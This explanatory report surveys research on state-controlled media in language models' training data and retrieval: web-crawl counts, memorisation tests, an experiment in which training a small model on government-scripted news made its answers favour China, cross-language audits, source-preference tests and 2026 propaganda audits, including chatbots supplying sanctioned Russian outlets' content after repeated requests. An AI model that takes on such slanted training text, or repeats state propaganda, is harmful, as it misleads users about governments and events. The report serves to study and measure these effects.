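Two independent lists of attacks can help estimate how many are missing. If one list has 60 attacks, another has 50 and they share 30, the second contains half of the attacks in the first. If it also contains half of all attacks, the total is about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. This assumes that every attack had the same chance of entering each list and that neither list copied the other. If copying raised the overlap to 45, the estimate would fall to about 67, a third too low.

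### Who controls each outlet

Knowing who controls an outlet helps an analyst judge whether its reports are independent. State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), classifies state and public media by three kinds of state control. Under *The State Media Matrix*, the state controls an outlet's funding if it directly provides at least half the annual budget. It controls governance if it owns most of the outlet or appoints most of the board on political grounds. It has editorial control if journalists can't decide independently what to publish, and this kind of control is the hardest of the three to establish. According to *State Media Monitor Methodology*, MJRC's researchers use press articles, reports by campaign groups and academics, and interviews.

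| Level | What the state controls |
|---|---|
| 1. State-controlled | Funding, governance and editorial line |
| 2. Captured public | Governance or ownership, and editorial line |
| 3. Captured private | Editorial line, without formal ownership |
| 4. Independent, state-funded and state-managed | Funding, and governance or ownership |
| 5. Independent, state-funded | Funding |
| 6. Independent, state-managed | Governance or ownership |
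| 7. Independent public | None of the three |

A government sets the editorial line at levels 1 to 3, so all three count as state-controlled media in the broader sense. Xinhua is at level 1, and South Korea's Yonhap news agency is at level 7. Captured private outlets are the easiest to mistake for independent ones. State Media Monitor cites Hungary, where the government reportedly controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation with no official state ownership.

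Labels can go out of date. MJRC's *The State of State Media 2021* (2021) placed Voice of America at level 4. Li and colleagues note that in 2025 State Media Monitor moved Voice of America's parent, the US Agency for Global Media, to level 1. The change also covers Radio Free Asia, which State Media Monitor now puts in the same category as Xinhua.

Their reports on the Tibetan flood still aren't equivalent. RFA quoted a resident who had walked to the disaster area, so its report has an independent origin even though a government controls the broadcaster. A newspaper at level 7 that reprinted Xinhua's toll would add no new evidence about it. The classification shows where a government could have shaped a report, but an analyst still has to find out how each outlet learned of the event.

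### Scoring the evidence about one event

A tester can combine these considerations into an evidence score for each event. The version below gives up to two points for each of five items. The points are rough judgements, and nobody has checked them against reporting rates.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | None or one | Two | Three or more |
| Access for reporters | Barred, or official tours only | Restricted, but some got in on their own | Free to travel and interview |
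| Communications | Cut off | Disrupted, or people risk punishment for posting | Working normally |
| Languages covered | No independent account | One language | Several, including a local one |
| Time elapsed | Under a week | A week to a year | Over a year |

The scorer first writes down the exact question and the date of scoring, because either can change the result. The scorer then traces each report to its origin and counts only sources that could independently check at least part of the answer. For example, a count from one village is a partial check on a national toll.

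The scorer should then check access and communications at the place and dates of the event, rather than the country's usual conditions, to judge whether more sources could have emerged. Languages matter because a search in one language can miss most of the reporting. In Cai and colleagues' data, the median event had 13 articles in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French, so a search only in French would have found nothing about at least half of the events.

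Time improves the evidence about an event only if people can use it to investigate, so the points for time can't exceed the points for access. Otherwise, an event that nobody could investigate would gain points every year.

Two disasters in China illustrate the method. For each, the question is roughly how many people died, and the scoring date is twelve days after the disaster.

| Item | Sichuan earthquake, 2008 | Tibet flood, 2026 |
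|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | 2 | 1 |
| Access for reporters | 1 | 0 |
| Communications | 1 | 1 |
| Languages covered | 2 | 1 |
| Time elapsed | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 7 | 3 |

In Sichuan, hundreds of Chinese journalists reached the scene despite an official ban, and Chinese and foreign outlets reported what they found. The earthquake had cut phone lines in the worst-hit areas. In Tibet, the government and the resident from Risur count as two origins. A few foreign outlets got in, but only on an official tour. Footage reached the outside world, but police punished people for posting. Independent accounts appeared in English, and a scorer who also found some in Tibetan would raise the total to 4. China was near the bottom of RSF's index in both years, so its country score would barely distinguish the two events.

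A different question about the same earthquake can get a different score. Officials in Sichuan obstructed people who investigated how many children had died in collapsed schools. For that question, access falls to 0, which also removes the point for time and lowers the total to 5 even if the other items stay the same. But a low score doesn't mean the official figure is wrong. Volunteers working with the artist Ai Weiwei collected the names of more than 5,000 dead pupils, close to the government's eventual count of 5,335.

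The score is meant to sort test questions into groups with better and worse evidence. It isn't a probability, so three points out of ten doesn't mean that an official toll has a 30% chance of being right. Two people should score each event separately, before they see any model's answers, and record the points for each of the five items as well as the total. They can then check whether their conclusions depend on how the items are weighted. For instance, counting independent origins twice gives Sichuan 9 out of 12 and Tibet 4 out of 12, so Sichuan still ranks higher.

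### Asking a model to rate press freedom

To save the time it takes to score hundreds of events by hand, a tester could have a language model rate each country's press instead. Loaiza and colleagues tested how well that works by asking six models every question in RSF's questionnaire about each of 180 countries, then comparing the scores with RSF's 2024 index. The models were versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon that have since been replaced, so the exact numbers may not apply to current ones.

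All six models rated most countries as less free than RSF's experts did, from 71% of countries for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. On average, DeepSeek's scores were 5.6 points below RSF's and ChatGPT's were 16.8 points below. The shortfall grew with press freedom, by about 2.5 points for every 10 points on RSF's scale, so a tester couldn't correct it by adding the same amount to every score. Two countries 40 points apart in the index would be only about 30 points apart in the models' ratings, and about 13 points apart in those of Falcon, the most extreme case.

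Part of this pattern may come from errors in RSF's scores. If RSF rates a country too highly by chance, the model's rating looks too low, and the country also appears among the freer ones. Chance errors would have to make up about a quarter of the variation in RSF's scores to explain the whole average pattern, which seems unlikely. Loaiza and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the pattern comes from the training text, because journalists in free countries publish plenty of criticism of their own press, while censors elsewhere suppress it.

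Models also rated the countries where their developers are based more favourably. DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points higher than RSF did, which would lift it from the "very serious" band to "difficult". After adjusting for how harshly each model rated countries overall, Loaiza and colleagues estimated a home advantage of 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 9.2 for Qwen, both Chinese, and of 9.5 for Gemini and 8.1 for ChatGPT, both American. Falcon gave the United Arab Emirates an advantage of only 1.9 points. The paper's text and figure are inconsistent about whether Mistral gave France any advantage.

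RSF's index is an imperfect measure of press freedom, so the models weren't necessarily wrong each time they differed from it. But using a model's own ratings to test its confidence creates a further problem, because state media in its training text can distort both. The model may assign high confidence to the official account of a massacre and also rate the evidence as good. Its confidence would then appear justified, and the test would miss the error it was meant to find.

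## State-controlled media in training text and its effect on answers

Developers rarely disclose the text they use to train commercial models, so outsiders can't measure how much of it comes from state media. Researchers instead study open datasets collected from the same web, then test commercial models for signs that they learned from similar text. They have found that state-controlled outlets supply very little of the web's English text but a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. Models also give more favourable descriptions of governments that control the press in those countries' languages than in English.

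### Counting pages by web address

In October 2026, Li and colleagues released WorldStateMedia, their dataset of 118 million state media articles. They built it in four steps.

1. They took a list of state and public media companies from State Media Monitor, along with its 2025 ratings of how far governments control them.
2. A language model filled in the web addresses of each company's outlets, and people checked and corrected them. This gave 1,183 addresses in 173 countries.
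3. A program collected every page at those addresses from FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2, its multilingual companion.
4. They kept countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages with more than 100,000, which left 136 countries and 114 languages.

Most of the analysis divides the outlets into "controlled" ones, where governments set the editorial line, and "independent" ones, which include public broadcasters such as the BBC.

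Other researchers can easily repeat this method, but it counts football results on Xinhua's website as state media and misses a Xinhua dispatch that a commercial site has copied. The list contains only current web addresses, so it can miss old pages from outlets that have since changed theirs. Countries whose state media are mostly radio and television, such as India, barely appear.

### The rise from 39% to 93% in English

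Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers opting out of web crawling.

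A website can publish a file that asks particular crawlers to stay away, or its server can refuse to send them pages. Most major established news sites block AI companies' crawlers, and FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says they do this to stop unpaid use of their articles. State media have less reason to block crawlers, because they exist to spread a government's message and don't usually charge readers.

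Blocking can raise the share of crawled pages that come from state-controlled outlets, even if those outlets publish nothing new. In a crawl with 600 controlled pages and 400 independent ones, the controlled share is 60%. If blocking leaves only 45 of the independent pages, the controlled share rises to 93%.

The real data showed a similar pattern. All state media together made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by each group's share of state media gives its share of all English text.

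| Group | Share of all English pages, 2013 | Share of all English pages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state and public media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The share of English text from state-controlled outlets therefore rose only slightly between those years, and it was probably about twice as high in early 2017. The 93% figure is mainly due to independent public broadcasters nearly disappearing from the crawls.

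Li and colleagues inferred the blocking from page counts, so changes in which sites the crawler visited may explain part of the drop. Blocking also leaves pages from earlier crawls in place, so a model trained on the whole of FineWeb can still learn from a decade of public broadcasters' reports on older events, but it will have fewer of their reports on events from 2025. Developers can also buy licences to use articles, and an open web collection doesn't show whether they have.

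The share of state media pages that count as controlled also depends on the labels used. The United States supplied 15.7 million English state media pages, more than any other country, and 58.3% of them count as controlled only because of the 2025 reclassification of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises over time, from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on the reclassification.

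Neither range describes news as a whole, because the dataset leaves out privately owned newspapers and broadcasters that no government controls. The 0.19% figure understates state media's share of news, because it is a share of all web pages, including shops and recipes. Li and colleagues did not calculate state media's share of news, but if news made up 5% of English pages, that share would be nearly 4%.

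### Languages with little other text

State media make up a far larger share of text in some smaller languages. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state media pages | Controlled outlets as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
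| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% |

Many of these languages have so little text that a few publishers can dominate it. A news agency with 20,000 articles online would supply a fifth of the pages in a language with 80,000 other pages, but only 0.02% in a language with 100 million others. Russian and Chinese state outlets publish a great deal, but they account for only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages because so many other people write in those languages.

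A publisher can dominate a small corpus without any censorship. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all the state media pages come from independent outlets, as they do in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. A model trained on these pages still depends heavily on a few newsrooms, but no government sets their editorial line.

About a tenth of Uyghur pages come from controlled outlets, but the Chinese government's share may be smaller. RFA has long published in Uyghur and often contradicts Beijing, yet it counts as controlled under the 2025 labels. If half of the controlled pages came from RFA, only about 5% of Uyghur pages would come from outlets that other governments control. Because the dataset is open, an analyst can and should count the controlled pages by web address before describing them as Chinese propaganda. The same check matters for Belarusian, Kazakh and Khmer, in which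 US-funded broadcasters have also published.

Even a widely used language can have little text on a particular subject. Li and colleagues compared articles from controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 English articles from Russia but only 4,066 from Ukraine. They grouped factual statements from the articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained statements only from Russian outlets. On most topics about Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements.

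Many independent reporters write about Crimea in English, so a model can learn from accounts other than those in state media. But a handful of state articles might make up almost all the training text about a remote district that no independent reporter has visited.

### State text on other websites

In the first of six studies they published together in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues looked for what they call state-coordinated media, news that the Chinese state scripted or selected. They compared the wording of documents instead of their web addresses, to find state text that other websites had copied. Their examples were 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

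They compared these articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open collection of web text. A program listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and measured how many runs two documents shared. If each document has 100 different runs and they share 20, their similarity is 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one found signs of copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

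About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state-coordinated media. The rate was much higher for political subjects, ranging from 3.3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. State-coordinated media can therefore be a small share of a model's training text overall but a much larger share of the text about subjects that a government most wants to control.

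Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news website, so a search by web address would have missed most of the others. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found such a small share of state media in Chinese, although the two teams used different collections and definitions.

A match doesn't mean the government wrote the whole document. Most matching documents shared only some passages with state-coordinated articles, and many were web pages that combined several unrelated items. Chinese officials and newspapers also use standard political phrases, which can spread without anyone copying a particular article.

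Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reported that state-produced news was 41 times as common in this kind of training text collection as Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counted state text wherever it appeared but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

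The second study tested whether commercial models had learned from such text. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text, each 20 words long. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and asked for the rest.

The test for memorisation allowed small differences between a model's output and the real ending. The score was the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A score below 0.4 counted as memorised, which allows up to seven changes when the longer text has 20 characters.

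The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. But the team chose phrases that were common in state media, so these rates don't show how much of all state media the models had memorised. A model that reproduces a phrase also won't necessarily treat its content as true.

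### Training a small model on scripted news

In the third study, Waight and colleagues added state text to a model themselves. They used Llama 2 13b, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. It had seen very little Chinese during its original training. They trained separate versions on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
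- random web pages that did not match state-coordinated media

The researchers saved a copy of each version of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and used the same English examples to train every copy to answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the question-answering training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country, while the version trained on random web pages still answered that it was an autocracy.

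The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, so a slight change in tone counts the same as a complete reversal. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

This experiment differs from commercial training because the model saw the state text after nearly everything else, and models tend to remember recent training text better than older text. A commercial model encounters state text among trillions of other tokens. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that the result was unsurprising after such concentrated exposure. Waight and colleagues replied that the experiment was only suggestive, which is why they also tested commercial models.

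### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese.

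The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers registered the questions and design in advance, so they couldn't pick questions that happened to support their theory.

A further test used models as judges to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Of each company's two models, the larger showed the bigger difference between languages. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese. Correcting the results with a sample of human ratings barely changed them.

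The fifth study used questions from real people, because questions written by researchers might be unusually provocative. It included 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese-language chatbot conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. In a sample of these, users asked for text such as school essays in about half and sought information or opinions in 30%. WildChat users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical chatbot users.

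### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study extended the comparison beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. This requirement makes it more likely that a country's own media supply much of the text in its language. Spanish would be a poor choice, for example, because many governments and independent outlets publish in it.

Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about 37 countries, their institutions and their leaders, in each country's own language and in English. They compared the results with each country's average score on RSF's press freedom index for 2022 and 2023. Six countries fell into the lowest band: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam.

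The less free a country's press was, the more the models tended to favour its government in the local language. In the freest countries, local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so. The pattern was weaker for questions about leaders, particularly with the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians.

The team also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages to check whether models were simply more positive in some languages. They generally found no similar link with press freedom, although the languages of less free countries produced somewhat more favourable answers about China. The main pattern held when they used V-Dem's ratings instead of RSF's, and when they used Spanish as the comparison language. With Chinese as the comparison language, it held for every model except Claude Sonnet.

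### Results for newer models

The models in the original audits are now obsolete. The research assistants, for example, judged answers that GPT-3.5 produced in November 2023. The team therefore repeated several of the studies on newer models and published the results on the project's website.

*Model Audit* put 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Six models served as judges, which reduced the influence of any one model's preferences. The paper excluded questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so its result covers a smaller and possibly less sensitive set.

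The link with press freedom also remained. Messing, a co-author who built the website, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and how much models favour a government in the local language. Models tended to favour governments more where the press was less free, and a correlation of −1 would be an exact straight-line relationship. The 38th country is China, which *Cross-National Audit* adds as a reference point.

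Messing also reports that newer models memorise much more state text, but part of that increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and let them write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The scoring program looked for the best match anywhere in the output, so a longer output had more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones within each newer model is more reliable, since both were tested the same way. These models still completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

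Testers who only compare a model's answers across languages could mistake a consistently one-sided model for a balanced one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, gave the more favourable answer about China in Chinese only 59% of the time, but its English answers were already very favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language, and by that measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

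### Other possible causes

Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations. They argue that influence from state-controlled media best explains all six together.

The most obvious alternative explanation is the general tone of text in a language, since people who write in Chinese may be kinder about China even when the state has no influence over them. The third study suggests that tone contributes, because random Chinese web pages also made the small model more favourable. But government-scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled articles on similar topics, which tone alone doesn't explain.

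Tone also doesn't easily explain the results across countries. If people everywhere wrote kindly about their own country, models should favour the governments of free countries in their local languages too, and they generally don't. But a free press may produce part of this pattern, because media companies that compete for readers publish more negative news, which could make models more critical of free countries in their own languages. The difference between free and censored countries would then reflect criticism in free countries as well as praise in censored ones.

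After a model learns from web text, developers train it to answer questions in a particular way. They may do this more thoroughly in English, which could also make the model's answers differ between languages. Waight and colleagues told a referee that such training often carries over between languages, which should reduce the differences. But it may not carry over fully, and outsiders can't inspect how companies train their models.

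The audits of commercial models also can't separate the effect of adding state text from the effect of removing criticism. A government can make a model more favourable to it by publishing thousands of flattering articles or by deleting critical ones. A developer can filter state media out of training text, but that can't restore reports that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write.

These objections weaken the claim that state media caused the whole difference in answers between languages, but the difference itself appeared with human judges, real users' questions and newer models. The evidence that models answer differently by language is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of that difference comes from state media.

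### Favourability, accuracy and confidence

The first two studies measure how much state text a web collection contains and whether models have memorised such text. The other four measure how favourable an answer is to a government. A favourable answer can be accurate and a critical one wrong, since governments that censor the media do sometimes build good railways or respond quickly to disasters. The judges chose which answer reflected better on a government and did not check either against the facts.

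NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested accuracy more directly by asking 11 chatbots about ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China social media users had spread. The chatbots did worse in Mandarin than in English. Ten claims are too few to estimate how often models are wrong about China, and because all ten were pro-China, the test can't show whether models also repeat false claims against China.

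Waight and colleagues ran one smaller test with factual answers, on childhood vaccines. They collected the recommended ages for 1,128 vaccine doses in 59 countries, then asked three models, in each country's main language, for those ages. The models most often gave the US schedule. Among the 487 recommendations that differed from the US ones, GPT-4o gave the local age about 8% of the time when the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time when it had 98%.

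Here, official text that dominated a language probably made answers more accurate, though most were still wrong for the country concerned. The question didn't name a country, so a model could only infer one from the language. The results show that text from one country can affect factual answers as well as opinions, even when the question comes from another country.

None of these tests recorded the models' confidence. Suppose someone asks a model about the 2026 flood in Tibet in both Chinese and English. The Chinese answer praises the rescue effort and gives a toll of 43 with 60% confidence. The English answer criticises the government's secrecy and gives the same toll with 90% confidence. The Chinese answer is more favourable to the government, but the two are equally accurate about the toll, and the English answer's confidence is harder to justify.

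## State-controlled sources in search and retrieval

Retrieval can correct some of what a model learned from state media, for example by finding RFA's report from Risur, but it can also bring in more state media. The result depends on the search system as well as the model.

### Where a search can go wrong

A chatbot with a search tool doesn't always use it. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of Persian-language answers about Iran from August 2026, found that Gemini ran a search for 21% of the Persian questions, compared with 54% of the same questions in English. It answered the rest from its parameters, usually without indicating to the user that it hadn't searched.

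A search can return only pages in the search engine's index, its stored collection of web pages. Gazzetta gave seven models the same commercial index, Exa, and rated each answer from 0 to 3, where 1 meant that the answer followed the Iranian state's account and 3 that it challenged that account. The models' averages ranged from 2.42 to 2.50. When five of the models used their own search systems, their averages ranged from 2.42 to 2.61. Some of the apparent difference between models' answers about Iran therefore comes from their search engines. Gazzetta had withdrawn two earlier reports after learning that its testing platform sent DeepSeek's and Mistral's searches to Exa without notice.

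The search system then ranks the pages in its index and passes the top few to the model. A common method turns the question and every page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Closeness measures relevance rather than truth, and it depends on the user's choice of words. Gazzetta asked about the same Iranian topics in the state's vocabulary and in the opposition's. With the models' own search systems, the average rating differed between the two vocabularies by 0.67 points for Claude, the least sensitive model, and by 1.08 for Kimi, the most sensitive. With Exa, the difference reached 1.5 points for Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, because questions in the state's vocabulary tended to retrieve pages that used the same vocabulary.

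The number of pages an answer cites also matters. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. The AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the first page of a traditional search had 10.3. If six of the ten highest-ranked pages reprint one dispatch, someone who reads all ten still sees four others, but an answer that cites only the top four may rely entirely on reprints. Of all the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in the AI products' answers, but the AI products' sources were no more credible than those of Google and Bing.

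Most searches are also in the language of the question. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), from the Estonian propaganda-tracking site Propastop, describes a study by researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga. They put 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election and related issues to four AI products in three languages. Among the 18,263 answers, 34.6% of those in Russian cited at least one source that the researchers classed as owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4% of those in Latvian.

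### When retrieved documents conflict

A model has to combine the pages it retrieves, and some may contradict each other. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the named source of a claim affects which version a model chooses. They used 373 invented people, buildings and organisations, so nothing in a model's training text could settle the answer. From these they made 7,440 conflicts, each consisting of two tables that were identical except for one detail, such as a date of birth.

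The sources, also invented, were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. They showed the models each pair of tables in both orders, because models often favour the first or last answer.

To isolate the effect of the source, they measured the probability of an answer with and without source labels:

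source preference = probability of the answer with sources named − probability of the same answer with no sources named

Suppose two tables list different opening years for a building, and a model gives 1931 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 62% when the table listing 1931 is attributed to a city archive and the other to a social media account, the model's preference for the archive is 12 percentage points.

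All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. When both claims had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Repetition reversed this ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired a claim from a government agency, the most favoured source, with a conflicting claim from social media accounts, the least favoured, and presented the accounts' claim in three ways.

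| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference | Favoured source |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One account, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

A second copy of the text from the same account had almost as much effect as a new source, while adding a second account without repeating the text made little difference. An analyst should do nearly the opposite, because a copy adds no support to a claim. Telling the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not by enough to restore the original ranking, and additional training worked better.

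In a separate test, Schuster and colleagues let the models avoid choosing between the two versions by adding the option "Can't be answered", a reasonable answer because both versions were equally plausible. Without source labels, eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59%. Adding the source labels made little difference to most models.

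Asking a model which sources are more credible is an unreliable substitute for this kind of test. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 pairs of source types. In 38 of 195 cases, the model's answer was the opposite of the choice it had made when resolving conflicts between sources.

All 13 models are older than those in today's leading chatbots, and they answered without reasoning step by step. The documents were also short tables in English, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a chatbot that reads long news articles.

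### Favouring governments where they control the press

Favouring a government agency over a stranger on social media is often sensible. A civil registry has better records of birth dates than most individuals, and in an open country, newspapers can expose an agency that publishes false records. Where the government controls the press, agencies and newspapers, the two most favoured kinds of source, may both give the government's account, and the only independent account may come from the least favoured kind, a stranger on social media.

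The same preference can therefore produce very different confidence gaps. Suppose a model always sides with officials against a local resident and gives each answer 85% confidence. In an open country, officials might turn out right in 90 of 100 such disagreements, for a confidence gap of −5 points. In a closed country, on questions about killings by soldiers, they might be right in only 30. The gap would then be +55 points, even though the model treated both governments alike. (These numbers are invented.)

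Repetition can add to the problem. A model that favours both official sources and repeated text would favour China's toll for the Tibetan flood because it was official and because it was widely reprinted, while the resident of Risur was one person in one report.

The governments in Schuster and colleagues' experiment were invented and had no history of censorship, so the results can't show whether a model would give less weight to claims from China's government than to claims from Japan's. Schuster and colleagues also point out that special interests can capture institutions, and that no single ranking of sources suits every context. Reversing the ranking would create new errors, because governments are often the best source for routine facts. In the Latvian audit, Claude used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to describe Latvia's electoral system. Latvia publishes the same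 information, so the choice of source is odd, but Propastop reports that answers to checkable factual questions were mostly accurate.

### Retrieving state media about disputed territories

Li and colleagues ran a retrieval experiment with real state media articles from their own dataset, whereas Schuster and colleagues used artificial documents. Li and colleagues used 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. Each question was in English or in the language of a country that claimed the territory. For Crimea, for example, the languages were Russian, Ukrainian and English.

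The documents the models could retrieve varied in two ways. The articles were either in English, which state outlets use mostly for foreign readers, or in other languages, which they use mostly for domestic readers. The search covered either the outlets of the country associated with the question's language or the outlets of every country that claimed the territory. Testing four models with each combination made 16 settings.

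Li and colleagues measured how often the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia. Compared with no retrieval, retrieving from state media lowered agreement in 8 of the 16 settings, raised it in 2 and made no clear difference in 6. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 settings, as expected, because Wikipedia was also the answer key. An answer about contested sovereignty can differ from Wikipedia without being wrong, so these results are stronger evidence that state media moved the models' answers away from Wikipedia than that it made them less accurate.

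Another measure compared how often answers agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and in the languages of its rivals. If answers agreed 80% of the time in the first and 40% in the second, the relative difference would be 100%. The difference was largest when a question in one country's language retrieved that country's English articles, and it exceeded 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. On average, a question in Russian produced a more one-sided answer when the model was given Russian outlets' English articles than when it was given their Russian ones. The English articles may be more one-sided, or models may be more likely to repeat claims made in English, but the experiment could not separate these causes.

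Pooling articles from all the rival countries made every model's answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Getting the same answer from a chatbot in three languages therefore doesn't show that the answer is right.

The other two models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four date from 2024, and Li and colleagues left testing newer models to later work.

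### Audits from 2026

Several groups tested more recent systems in 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment with NewsGuard. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports on RSF's tests in June and August. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark released by the Institute of the Estonian Language. The groups gave the systems different tasks and counted different outcomes.

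| Audit | What it asked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions in English about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran | Answers that rejected the claim | About three-quarters |
| NATO-accredited centre | 54 questions about Latvia in Latvian, Russian and English | Answers citing a source tied to a hostile state | 4% in Latvian, 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English |
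| Gazzetta | 48 prompts about Iran, 36 of them in Persian | Answers that followed the state's account | 7.6% |
| RSF | Requests for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions | Chatbots that supplied it | Three of six readily, two after repeated requests |
| Institute of the Estonian Language | 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives | A score from 1 to 5, where 1 means repeating the propaganda | Claude models scored highest, Mistral's in the bottom third |

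NPR and NewsGuard asked two questions about each false claim, a neutral one and one that assumed the claim was true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The six chatbots had a lower rate of complete failure than traditional search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

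This strict standard penalised answers that gave the warning too late. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and noted only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Each false claim accounted for 12 of the 180 answers, so one unusually easy or hard claim could change the overall success rate by almost seven percentage points.

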